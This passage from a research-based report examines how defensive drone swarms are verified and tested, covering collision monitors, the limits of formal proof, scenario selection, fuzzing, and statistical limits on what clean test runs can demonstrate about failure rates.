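If the boxes do not overlap, the drones cannot collide before the received box expires, as long as the assumptions hold. The boxes are deliberately too large, so the method should raise some false alarms but miss no collisions. At the top speed of 10 metres a second, a drone covers 40 metres in four seconds. With a margin of 1.5 metres for position and 1.5 metres a second for speed, its box extends roughly 47.5 metres ahead. Two drones flying straight at each other at that speed would detect the danger when they were about 95 metres apart.

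The guarantee depends on the GPS error staying within the margin and on the agreement of all the drones' clocks, which the system sets from GPS at the start. It also depends on a simplified model that predicts each drone's movement from its current velocity, so a drone that swerves hard could leave its own box before it broadcasts a new one.

The software broke one of the timing assumptions. In the first set of flights, calculating a box took up to 16 thousandths of a second instead of the intended five. The program started another round whenever time remained, without checking whether there was enough to finish it. Phillips and colleagues then made the program predict how long the next round would take, which kept calculation times close to the target in the second set of flights.

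Radio was a much bigger problem, because the drones received only about 60% of the messages they expected. Phillips and colleagues calculated that if a drone sends five messages, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The calculation depends on each loss being independent. If a hill or a jammer blocks the signal for three seconds, all five messages may be lost.

Delay makes the figure even less reliable. Messages took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds on average in one test with eight drones, but in the second set of flights the slowest took 2.8 seconds. If every message took that long, only three boxes could arrive during the four seconds before a collision, and the chance of receiving at least one would fall to about 94%, with little time left to brake. Phillips and colleagues' formula for spacing the messages adds the delay to the four seconds, although a late message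 leaves less time to act.

A drone that receives no message carries on flying. Under a stricter rule that made drones brake whenever a message was missing, the swarm would hardly move. Each drone expects seven messages every half second, and at a 40% loss rate all seven would arrive only about 3% of the time.

The drones flew a simple mission, tracking a target on the ground over an area of 7,800 square metres. The ground station then ordered them all to the same point at the same altitude, to imitate a faulty command from the swarm's controller. The monitors detected all 140 forced collisions an average of 3.2 seconds before impact, and the drones avoided every one.

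This is good evidence that the method can work outdoors with a poor radio link. But the average warning time doesn't show how close the worst case came. The paper's 140 flights are also individual drone flights, spread over six swarm deployments, so it is unclear how many of the forced collisions were separate trials. Drones converging on one point in the same deployment share the weather and much of the radio interference.

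The computers could in theory check the boxes of 3,968 drones, but Phillips and colleagues expect the radio network to fail well before that. The method requires every aircraft to broadcast a box, so it could help keep interceptors apart but does not protect a rescue helicopter that isn't broadcasting one.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a model applies to real drones only as far as the model matches them. In the proof, the border drones turn around instantly, but a real drone needs time and space to turn. Engineers can add a margin for this, but they need measurements from flights to show that the margin is large enough. The collision monitor had a sound mathematical basis before anyone flew it, but only the flights revealed that 40% of its messages would go missing.

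The property can also be the wrong one to check, in which case the swarm passes verification but fails validation. A model checker could confirm that a swarm assigns a drone to every intruder within five seconds, but that result would not show whether the drones stop any of them.

The hardest property to write is one that rules out false engagements. The obvious candidate is G (engages(x) → hostile(x)), which means that the swarm engages only hostile objects. The formula is easy to write, but checking it requires labels that identify the hostile objects. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's models, engineers supply such labels before the check begins, so a proof would depend on the labels being correct.

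Engineers could instead prove G (engages(x) → classified_hostile(x)), meaning that the swarm engages only objects its software has classified as hostile. A proof would rule out some serious programming errors, but not misclassification. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that their system had classified as hostile.

Another option is to define "hostile" in terms sensors can measure. An object might count as hostile if it is inside the buffer zone, is flying towards the protected site and has not answered an identification query. A model checker can work with that definition, but the friendly drone with the broken transmitter from the earlier example would meet it too. Whether an object is really hostile depends on who sent it and why, which sensors cannot measure directly. A proof can show that a swarm always follows its definition of "hostile", but engineers need evidence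 from real objects to learn how often the definition is wrong.

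## How are the scenarios and environments for testing chosen?

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a defensive swarm might meet, so the value of their tests depends on which situations they pick. They can sample systematically from a list of conditions, or use a program that searches for conditions in which the swarm fails. Both approaches have exposed faults that programmers overlooked, but they cover only the conditions and kinds of failure that somebody thought to include.

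The evidence all comes from simulations of civilian drones and small wheeled robots and from a few laboratory flights, not from defensive swarms.

### Too many combinations to test

Suppose testers describe each test by eight factors: wind, visibility, radio interference, terrain, the number of intruders, their direction, other air traffic, and the number of working interceptors. If each factor has four values, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Flying each combination once would take about 45 years at four test flights a day. Simulation is faster, but with ten values per factor there are 100 million combinations. At a minute per combination, one computer would take about 190 years to run them all.

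Pairwise testing, a common form of combinatorial testing, needs far fewer runs because it only requires every pair of values from different factors to occur together in at least one run. For example, fog must occur at least once with jamming and at least once with a friendly drone nearby, but not necessarily with both. Eight factors form 28 pairs of factors, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 448 pairs of values to cover. Each run covers 28 of them, so testers need at least 448/28 = 16 runs. In practice, they need a few dozen. Sixteen would be enough only if no pair of values occurred twice, which is impossible with more than five factors of four values each.

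Pairwise testing can miss a fault that appears only when three values coincide. A swarm might recognise friendly drones when it faces both fog and jamming, but not when a third condition is added. The eight factors have 3,584 such three-way combinations, and a list of 24 runs covers at most 1,344 of them, or 37.5%. Covering them all takes at least 64 runs.

Pairwise testing can also miss faults that depend on a value between the ones tested, or on the order of events, such as whether the radio link fails before or after a drone commits to an intruder. Some combinations are impossible, such as having no intruders and having them approach from the north. Testers have to remove these combinations without losing the valid pairs in the same run.

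### Why it isn't enough to count tested code

Testers of ordinary software often measure coverage as the share of the program's code that their tests have run. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) explains that testers learn little about a swarm from this measure, because a drone repeats the same instructions throughout its flight. A few tests therefore run most of the code, and very different tests produce similar coverage figures. The swarm's behaviour depends much more on the numbers that go into those instructions, such as the angle at which another object approaches.

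Two drones might run exactly the same lines of code when they pass each other safely and when they collide. For a swarm, measuring which situations the tests cover is therefore more useful than measuring which lines of code they run.

### How one requirement becomes many scenarios

*A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a requirement that a drone fly through several waypoints in gusts of 23 miles an hour (about 37 kilometres an hour) without hitting the ground, a stationary object or another aircraft. The requirement specifies the speed of the gusts but not the wind's direction, the rain, the light or the terrain, all of which could affect the result.

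On one simulation platform, a tester defines the mission, the conditions and the rules to check, such as a minimum distance between drones. The software then creates more versions of the test by varying the conditions within a range, runs them all, and reports which rules the drones broke.

For a patrol of four interceptors, the requirement might lead to these tests:

- **Basic case:** gusts of 23 mph from the north, in dry daylight over open ground.
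- **Direction:** the same route with the wind from the east, south and west.
- **Uneven wind:** a building shelters one drone while its neighbour flies in the open.
- **Poor visibility:** heavy rain at dusk, when cameras are less likely to detect obstacles.
- **Around the limit:** gusts of 20, 23 and 26 mph.

The swarm passes if the drones reach every waypoint, hit nothing and keep their minimum separation. Uneven wind matters more for a swarm than for a single drone because an exposed drone may drift into a sheltered one, whereas drones in the same gust tend to drift together. A crash in a 26 mph wind would not violate the requirement, but the designers would learn that the swarm has little margin.

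Agrawal and colleagues chose the conditions to vary by reading research and public reports of drone incidents, including collisions with a hot-air balloon in Idaho and a construction crane in Kent. They sorted these conditions into six groups: terrain and location, GPS, communications, weather and light, human operation, and hardware faults. Incident reports are a good source because they describe conditions that have already caused trouble, but they are less helpful for situations that few drones have faced, such as a raid on a site that a swarm defends.

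### Filling a grid of situations

Situation coverage is the share of listed situations that the tests have exercised. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applied it to a single simulated quadcopter that surveys a mine, but testers could use the same procedure for a swarm.

They started from a model of what can vary in a mine, which gave thousands of combinations. They kept five of its factors, each with two values: whether the route turns a corner, whether an obstacle is in the way, whether any waypoint is near a wall, whether the mine is lit or completely dark, and whether a person is present. This makes 2⁵ = 32 situations, each with its own cell in a grid.

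The program picks a situation at random, marks its cell and runs the simulation. During the flight, it checks whether the drone avoids collisions and slows down near people, and it records any violation. It repeats these steps until it reaches a preset stopping point. Coverage is the number of marked cells divided by 32.

Random picks often repeat a situation. On average, 32 independent picks cover only about 64% of the grid, and covering all of it takes about 130. Repeats are still useful if details within the situation change, such as the obstacle's exact position.

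In total darkness, the drone managed to turn a corner with the help of its depth camera, but then hit a bar. Proma and colleagues also planted three faults to see whether the tests would expose them:

- When the software detected people three seconds late, the drone failed to slow down.
- When it received a false collision warning every 20 seconds, it hit a wall.
- When the software used a looser definition of reaching a waypoint, the drone went off course and crashed.

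The tests exposed all three faults, but that is a small sample, and the researchers who chose the faults had also designed the tests. They did not compare their method with another, or report the resources it required or the final coverage.

### Evolving harder environments

A swarm may handle most situations in a grid easily. Evolutionary testing uses the results of earlier tests to create harder ones. In a University of York doctoral thesis, *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, Wei (2018) tried this on simulated wheeled robots with algorithms for flocking, collecting food items and dividing up a transport task.

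In the flocking trial, ten robots had to follow another robot across an arena 6 metres wide and stay together. They did this without losing a member when the arena was empty. Wei then used a program to design obstacles:

1. The program creates 20 random layouts of eight obstacles, each with a clear path to the goal.
2. It runs the swarm in every layout and scores its performance from 0 to 1.
3. It takes the two layouts in which the swarm did worst, combines their obstacles into two new layouts, and occasionally changes an obstacle at random.
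4. It adds the new layouts, discards the two in which the swarm did best, and repeats the process for 50 generations.

The score is (1 + ψ)R/(2T), where T is the number of robots at the start, R is the number still in the group, and ψ measures how well their directions agree, from 0 to 1. If all ten robots stay together and face the same way, the score is 1. If one gets lost and the other nine face the same way, it is 2 × 9/20 = 0.9. The score is zero if fewer than five robots remain.

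After 5,000 simulations with each method, the swarm scored 0.215 on average in the evolved layouts and 0.654 in random ones. This comparison overstates the evolutionary method's advantage, because Wei compared the final 100 evolved layouts with 100 picked at random from the 5,000 random layouts. A tester would look first at the worst of those 5,000.

Wei's other comparison is more convincing. He sorted failures into 20 types by the relative speed and direction of the two parts when the group split. With 12,000 simulations for each method, the evolved layouts produced 17 types, which included all eight that the random layouts produced. He counted failures in all 12,000 random layouts but only in the last 400 evolved ones, which, if anything, favoured random testing. But the types describe how the group split, not why, so the 17 types may have far fewer than 17 causes.

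The evolved tests also led to more failures than random ones for the other two algorithms. But searching takes extra work, because testers have to tune the search itself. Wei estimated that analysing a single setting could take 10,000 simulations, and he used a university computing cluster. His simulations also left out sensor noise and breakdowns, so they could not have revealed the partially failed robots that held back Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm.

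### Fuzzing for new reactions

Fuzzing also keeps changing the inputs in search of a failure, but it needs a way to measure whether a change was useful. SwarmFlawFinder, which Jung and colleagues built, checks whether the change produced a reaction that earlier inputs had not.

One testing program adds an outside drone to a simulated mission to disturb the swarm without hitting it. The program then repeats the simulation with each object removed in turn, including the outside drone, the obstacles and the members of the swarm. If a drone's path changes a lot when an obstacle is removed, that obstacle had a strong influence on the drone. These differences form a profile of what influenced each drone. If the profile is new, the program changes the test slightly to explore similar situations. If it resembles an earlier profile, the program makes a larger change. A mission counts as a failure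 if a member of the swarm crashes or the mission takes more than about twice its usual time.

Jung and colleagues found 46 swarm algorithms with public code. Only 26 of them would run, and only four of those both showed cooperation and allowed outside objects. The four were Adaptive Swarm, which moves drones in formation, and three search algorithms called SocraticSwarm, Sciadro and Pietro's. The researchers tested each for 24 hours on a desktop computer, with four to 15 drones.

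Of nearly 6,000 missions, 4,684 failed. Many failures were alike, and the researchers reduced them to 42 distinct ones with 15 root causes. In 15 of the 42, drones hit each other; in 13, they hit something else; in 11, the mission was slow; and in three, it stalled. The algorithms' developers confirmed all 42.

Some of the causes were simple oversights. In Adaptive Swarm, the leader had no code for avoiding the other drones, because the developers assumed it would always fly ahead of them. In SocraticSwarm, drones bid for tasks, but the program did not exclude crashed drones from the bidding, so the swarm could assign a task to one and wait indefinitely for it to finish.

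Jung and colleagues compared their program with a version that did not use the profiles. The full program found about 26% more failures and covered 63.5% of the known reaction profiles, while the simpler version covered 28.5%. The simpler version did better when they confined it to the area the full program had searched, but it still missed three of the causes, which depended on precise timing.

### Fuzzing towards a broken rule

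*RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how close the swarm comes to breaking rules on distance from obstacles, speed, acceleration, spacing between neighbours, and progress towards the goal. For example, if a drone must stay at least 2 metres from obstacles and is 5 metres away, its margin is 3 metres. A negative margin means that the drone has broken the rule. The program combines the margins into one score for the whole swarm and favours changes that reduce it. If two missions both pass, the one with the smaller margin is a better place to look for a failure.

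Zhou and colleagues compared RSFuzz with SwarmFlawFinder on three algorithms, with 2,000 simulated missions for each method.

| Algorithm and swarm size | Method | Failed missions | Hours | Distinct faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm, 4 drones | SwarmFlawFinder | 1,521 | 53.9 | 20 |
| Adaptive Swarm, 4 drones | RSFuzz | 1,803 | 43.6 | 24 |
| Pietro's, 15 drones | SwarmFlawFinder | 1,691 | 82.3 | 5 |
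| Pietro's, 15 drones | RSFuzz | 1,961 | 67.5 | 7 |
| Howard's, 6 drones | SwarmFlawFinder | 583 | 7.9 | 2 |
| Howard's, 6 drones | RSFuzz | 1,047 | 7.4 | 4 |

RSFuzz found more faults in less time for all three. A second version did even better, finding 25, nine and seven faults, but it let the outside drone jump instantly from one place to another, so some of those failures may be impossible in real flight.

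The results need some caution because Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild SwarmFlawFinder from its published description for at least one algorithm, and their copy may perform worse than the original. The number of failed missions also overstates how much a tester learns, since 1,803 failures in Adaptive Swarm came from 24 faults.

The two papers' gains over random testing are not comparable either. RSFuzz caused more than six times as many failures in Adaptive Swarm as random tests did (1,803 against 278). Jung and colleagues reported a gain of only about 26% for their program, but they compared it with a random version that still explored similar tests after each failure, which made it a stronger baseline.

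RSFuzz missed three faults in Adaptive Swarm that SwarmFlawFinder had found, all of which made missions stall or run slowly. Its score led it towards crashes, which ended the missions before they could stall. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving more weight to progress towards the goal. Similarly, a search for collisions in a defensive swarm might never find the case in which the drones respond too slowly and let an intruder through, so testers should search separately for false engagements and missed intruders.

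### A test matrix for a defensive swarm

A test matrix lists each scenario with its environment and the result that counts as a pass. The following invented example is for ten interceptors that guard a camp.

| | Scenario | Environment | The swarm passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat and no other traffic all night | Clear and calm | It engages nothing and keeps the whole boundary covered |
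| 2 | No threat, but a flock of geese crosses the buffer zone | Dawn, with a low sun | It engages nothing |
| 3 | No threat, but an unannounced air ambulance flies over | Rain, with gusts of 23 mph | It engages nothing and keeps clear of the helicopter |
| 4 | Two intruders arrive as a friendly drone with a broken transmitter flies home | Fog | It stops both intruders and spares the friendly drone |
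| 5 | Three intruders arrive just after the swarm loses contact with its ground station | Hills and radio interference | It follows its lost-contact rules, stays in its area and stops the intruders |
| 6 | Two intruders come from opposite sides while one interceptor has a dead camera and a working radio | Night | It covers for the faulty drone and stops both |
| 7 | Five intruders arrive and one turns back towards a civilian airport | Clear, with airliners landing | It stops the other four, and no drone leaves its area |
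| 8 | Twenty intruders arrive together | Clear | It stops at least the agreed number without a collision |

Three of the eight scenarios contain no threat, because testing only attacks would not show how the swarm behaves when nothing is attacking. Testers have to judge the results of these three together with those from the other five, since a swarm that never engages anything could pass every no-threat scenario.

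Scenario 3 resembles the shooting down of the border agency's unannounced drone, and scenario 4 resembles the attack on Tower 22.

Each scenario also needs testing in other environments. The geese might cross in fog, and the helicopter might come at night. Pairwise testing, which covers every pair of conditions at least once, can keep the number of versions manageable. The most dangerous factors can be tested in three-way combinations.

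Testers then decide where to run each test. *A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust, Secure, Resilient, and Safe Autonomous*, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), describes four phases: testing each component alone, simulating the whole fleet, connecting real hardware to the simulation, and flying. The framework includes lost communications and drone failures, partly because losing one vehicle can severely affect a mission. Scenario 3 is too dangerous to fly with a real ambulance and live interceptors, so testers would use simulation, where it is accurate enough, or a stand-in aircraft.

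### After a fault: fix it and test again

If the swarm brings down the friendly drone in scenario 4, the engineers save the exact conditions, repeat the test to confirm the failure, find the cause and change the software. They then repeat that test and all the earlier ones (regression testing), because a rule that makes the swarm more careful about silent drones could easily make it slower to stop the twenty intruders in scenario 8.

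Jung and colleagues had this kind of trouble with Adaptive Swarm. After fixing each fault separately, they ran the fuzzer for another 24 hours and no longer saw that fault. But when they combined all the fixes, two conflicted and both faults remained. They resolved the conflict by choosing smaller values for two settings. Another fix stopped drones from flying into walls as they hurried back to the group, but it often left the swarm stuck until the researchers added one more.

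An improved algorithm needs new tests as well as the old ones. Wei found that his robots tended to lose the group when they had to slow down and turn sharply at an obstacle, so he made robots that fell behind move and turn faster. In the layouts that had evolved against the original algorithm, the average score rose from 0.215 to 0.398. He then evolved 100 new layouts against the improved algorithm, and it scored only 0.331. The original scored 0.193 in those layouts, so the improvement was real, but the old tests did not show the new version's worst performance.

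A swarm may also behave differently each time it runs the same test. One run without problems could be luck, so engineers use statistics to decide how many more runs they need.

### Full coverage of a poor list

A team that tests all 32 situations in Proma and colleagues' grid can report 100% coverage. Adding dust as a sixth factor with two values doubles the list to 64 situations and cuts coverage to 50%, even though the drone and the tests are the same. Adding airflow and moisture as well brings the list to 256 situations and coverage to 12.5%. Proma and colleagues started from a model of the mine that included all three factors, but kept their first grid small to make it manageable.

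The values can also be too broad. A tester might mark "birds" as covered after one gull flies past, though a flock of geese could look much more like a group of drones on radar. If the only values for lighting are "normal" and "absent", they leave out dusk and glare.

A coverage figure also gives every situation the same weight. A team that has tested 31 of 32 situations has 97% coverage, whether the untested one is a light breeze or an unannounced air ambulance.

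Incident reports and hazard analysis can improve the list of test scenarios. Proma and colleagues used guide words from hazard analysis, such as "late" and "more", to choose which faults to plant. The same words could suggest new situations for a defensive swarm, such as a friendly drone answering an identification query late, or more friendly drones returning at once than planned. Air traffic controllers and air ambulance pilots should also help write the list, because they know which flights are likely to arrive unannounced.

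## How much does a run of clean tests prove?

A swarm that passes every test may still fail fairly often in use. A few hundred clean tests set only a loose upper limit on the failure rate, and even that limit holds only if the tests are independent, resemble real use and all run the same software.

The evidence is mostly mathematics, along with studies of self-driving cars and flight software and some simulations of robot swarms, but none of it comes from a defensive swarm.

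### The limit that zero failures sets

Suppose a swarm fails on a fraction p of its flights, and each flight is independent of the others. The chance of one clean flight is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean run is unlikely. Testers usually rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of:

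(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Clean flights | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Time needed at four flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 50 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 years |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 205 years |

The figure of 200 flights comes from a British trial that the next section describes. A swarm that failed on 1.5% of its flights would have a 5% chance of getting through 200 test flights without a failure. If it then flew 20 missions a day, it would fail about every three days.

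These limits are at 95% confidence, which means that if the failure rate were above 1.5%, a clean run of 200 flights would happen less than 5% of the time. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1.5%. Testers who want 99% confidence have to use 4.6/n instead of 3/n, which raises the limit after 200 flights to 2.3%.

A flight counts towards n only if the failure could have happened on it. If a friendly aircraft appeared on just 20 of the 200 clean flights, n is 20 for attacks on friendly aircraft, and the swarm could still attack one in seven of those it encounters.

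A single failure also raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a team that wants to show a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 needs about 4,700 flights if one of them fails, compared with 3,000 if none do.

### Statistical model checking

Testers can run far more simulated missions than real ones. In statistical model checking, they run a model of the swarm many times with random variations and count how often a stated property holds. *Statistical Model Checking for Probabilistic Temporal Epistemic Logics* presents this method as an alternative to exhaustive checking when engineers can accept some loss of accuracy to save time and memory.

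A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of runs:

n = ln(2/d)/(2e²)

Here e is the largest error the testers will accept, and d is the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than that. For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, e is 0.01 and d is 0.05. Since ln 40 is about 3.69, n is 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. At a minute per run, one computer would finish in about 13 days.

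The formula does not depend on the number of drones or states, so a swarm of 100 needs no more runs than a swarm of ten, although each run may take longer. Sampling can therefore be used even when a swarm has too many possible states to check them all.

An error of one percentage point is fine for common events. If a simulated swarm stops every intruder in 87% of raids, the testers can be fairly sure that the model's true rate is between 86% and 88%. But that error is too large for measuring a false engagement rate of one in 1,000, and cutting it to one in 10,000 would take about 184 million runs by this formula. The zero-failure limit is more useful for rare failures, because 18,400 clean runs would rule out any rate above about one in 6,000.

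*Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (Herd, Luck and colleagues, 2015) uses simulation and statistical checking to estimate how likely a robot swarm is to show particular emergent behaviours. A related paper, *Quantitative Analysis of Multiagent Systems Through Statistical Model Checking* (Herd, Miles and colleagues, 2015), also divides runs into fragments so that testers can ask more detailed questions. For a defensive swarm, testers could cut a ten-minute run into 60 ten-second pieces and count how many contain a gap in the defence. The count would show how often the swarm leaves a gap, as well as whether it ever does.

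Herd and colleagues based their results on 100 runs on a desktop computer. By Hoeffding's formula, an estimate from 100 runs could be off by about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is precise enough to demonstrate the method but not to certify a swarm. Fragments provide more data, but those from the same run are related, so 60 fragments provide less evidence than 60 separate runs.

Every run has to end, so sampling also works only for properties that a finite run can settle, as Herd, Miles and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Quantitative analysis of multi-agent systems through statistical verification of simulation traces*. Progress properties therefore need a deadline, as described earlier.

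### Where the assumptions fail

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, that they come from the conditions of actual use, and that the software stays the same.

**Independence.** Flights on the same afternoon share the weather, the radio conditions and often mistakes in preparation. Drones in the same swarm share even more. The collision monitor described earlier prevented every forced collision in 140 flights, but those flights came from only six swarm deployments. If the 140 flights were independent, the testers could rule out a failure rate above about 2%. If each deployment counts as only one trial, they can rule out only a rate above 39% per deployment.

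*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) deals with this by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous one failed. If that chance is much higher than the overall failure rate, failures come in clusters. An unreliable swarm may then have long stretches of clean runs, and testers may see only one of those stretches.

**Conditions of use.** Suppose a swarm fails on 0.1% of missions in clear weather and 20% in fog, and a tenth of its real missions are in fog. Its overall failure rate is about 2.1%. If the testers fly only in clear weather, they have an 82% chance of completing 200 flights without a failure. They would then report that the failure rate is probably no higher than 1.5%, which is too low because they never tested in fog.

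*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. A team that fixes a fault or retrains a learned policy after 2,900 clean flights therefore has to start counting again, unless it can show that the change did no harm. A swarm can also change while its code stays the same, for example when its owner adds drones.

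The limits are still useful for checking exaggerated claims. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, recommends asking whether a claim would hold even under the best possible conditions, with nothing changing between the tests and real use. By that standard, 200 clean flights cannot by themselves show a failure rate as low as one in 1,000, however well the testers ran them.

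### Tests designed to cause failures

Fuzzing and evolutionary testing search for situations in which the swarm fails, so the share of failed tests does not measure how often the swarm would fail in use. In the comparison of fuzzers described earlier, the same algorithm failed 14% of random tests but 90% of the tests that one fuzzer chose.

Importance sampling can correct for this if testers know how often each situation occurs in reality. They weight each run by the real frequency of its situation divided by that situation's frequency in the tests. They then add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs.

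Suppose a friendly drone with a broken transmitter flies home through fog on one mission in 1,000. Testers put this situation in half of their 1,000 runs, and the swarm attacks the friendly drone in 50 of those 500. The raw failure rate is 5%, but each of these runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the corrected rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one failure in 10,000 missions. Ordinary random testing would need about 500,000 runs to produce 50 such failures.

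This measures the danger from one rare situation very efficiently, but it provides little evidence about the other missions. The swarm had no failures in the 500 ordinary runs, but that only rules out a failure rate above 0.6% in ordinary conditions, which is 60 times the corrected estimate of one in 10,000. The testers therefore cannot claim that the estimate is the swarm's overall failure rate.

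The correction is also only as accurate as the estimates of how often each situation occurs in real use. If the silent friendly drone turns up in fog on one mission in 100, the true rate is ten times as high. For a defensive swarm at a new site, the records needed to tell which figure is right may not exist.

Correcting a fuzzer's results is harder, because the fuzzer picks each test in response to earlier ones and testers may not know how likely it was to pick a given situation. It is simpler to use the fuzzer to find faults, fix them, and then estimate the failure rate from a separate random sample.

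### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft control systems have much stricter targets than one failure in 1,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies.

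Extrapolating from past fixes may not avoid the wait. A reliability growth model projects how the failure rate will fall as engineers fix more faults. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, applied this method to data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and about 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last few faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

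Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, also argued in the 1990s that testing cannot demonstrate such extreme reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

Testing self-driving cars raises the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, the same figure the 3/n rule gives. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

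That is the most favourable case, since it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars' death rate is low enough. However, a few million miles without a failure could be enough for injuries and crashes, because these are much more common.

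How much testing can show about a defensive swarm also depends on the failure rate its owner can accept. If the owner can accept losing one friendly drone in every 1,000 encounters, 3,000 clean encounters would be expensive but possible. The acceptable rate for shooting down crewed aircraft would be far lower, and flight tests probably couldn't demonstrate it. Ashmore (2014), who worked at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on the reliability of software in general in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

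Simulation makes it much easier to do enough runs. At a minute per run, 100 computers could complete 300,000 runs in about two days. But a clean result would only set an upper limit on the simulated swarm's failure rate, and the real swarm might fail for reasons the simulator leaves out.

### How earlier evidence reduces the number of tests

The zero-failure limit leaves out what engineers may already know about the swarm from proofs, earlier tests and experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with the new test results. It starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and adjusts those probabilities as results come in.

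Few people could honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate, and when there are no failures, an arbitrary choice of those probabilities can strongly affect the answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000. The method then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

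Suppose assessors with that belief want to be 95% confident that a swarm fails on no more than one mission in 1,000. After clean tests, the least favourable case has only two possibilities:

- a 90% chance that the swarm is good and fails on one mission in 10,000
- a 10% chance that it is bad and fails on slightly more than one in 1,000.

A good swarm would get through 830 missions without a failure 92% of the time, but a bad one would do so only about 44% of the time. After 830 clean missions, the probability that the swarm is good is therefore:

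(0.9 × 0.92)/(0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) ≈ 0.95

The assessors need 830 clean missions, compared with about 3,000 if they rely on tests alone. But the saving depends on how confident they were at the start:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean missions needed to claim 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 830 |
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 10% | about 5,710 |
| None stated (zero-failure limit) | about 3,000 |

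Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the method to RAND's problem. The required distance fell from RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million with 10% prior confidence. RAND's analysis and Zhao's use "confidence" in different senses, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much testing each approach requires.

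In the swarm example, the tests raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of the confidence comes from the prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure partly on the fraction of similar systems with similar proofs that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. They also point to simple safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional methods even if the main software relies on machine learning.

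Defensive swarms have little public history of this kind. A verified runtime monitor could justify some prior confidence that the drones won't collide. Prior confidence that they won't engage the wrong target is much harder to justify, because a proof cannot establish that an object classified as hostile really is hostile. The Bayesian method therefore probably reduces the number of tests needed for collisions more than the number needed for attacks on friendly aircraft, which are the more serious danger.

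A strong prior also helps less after a failure. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, with a single fatal crash, conservative inference required 3.88 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, while a standard Bayesian calculation that initially treated all failure rates as equally likely required 1.15 billion. However many clean tests follow, conservative inference cannot support a claim of a failure rate lower than the one in the assessor's original belief, which is one in 10,000 for the swarm.

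The same approach can carry some evidence over from an old version of the software to a new one. Suppose the old version of a self-driving car has completed the 69 million clean miles. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are only 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessors had a strong belief about the old version's failure rate but can judge the new version only by comparison with the old one.

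*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another use of the method, called confidence bootstrapping. The owner deploys a system in stages, keeping the risk low at first and expanding its use as evidence of safe operation accumulates. A defensive swarm could start at a remote site, with interceptors that catch drones in nets. Few friendly aircraft fly there, though, so even a long clean record would add little evidence about false engagements at a busy site.

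## Do test results hold in the field and against an opponent who adapts?

A swarm often does worse in the real world than in simulation, and its past results may not predict its performance at all once an opponent studies it for weaknesses. Testers can deal with the gap between simulation and the real world by making each test more realistic than the last. Adaptive opponents are harder to deal with because they can change tactics after the tests are over.

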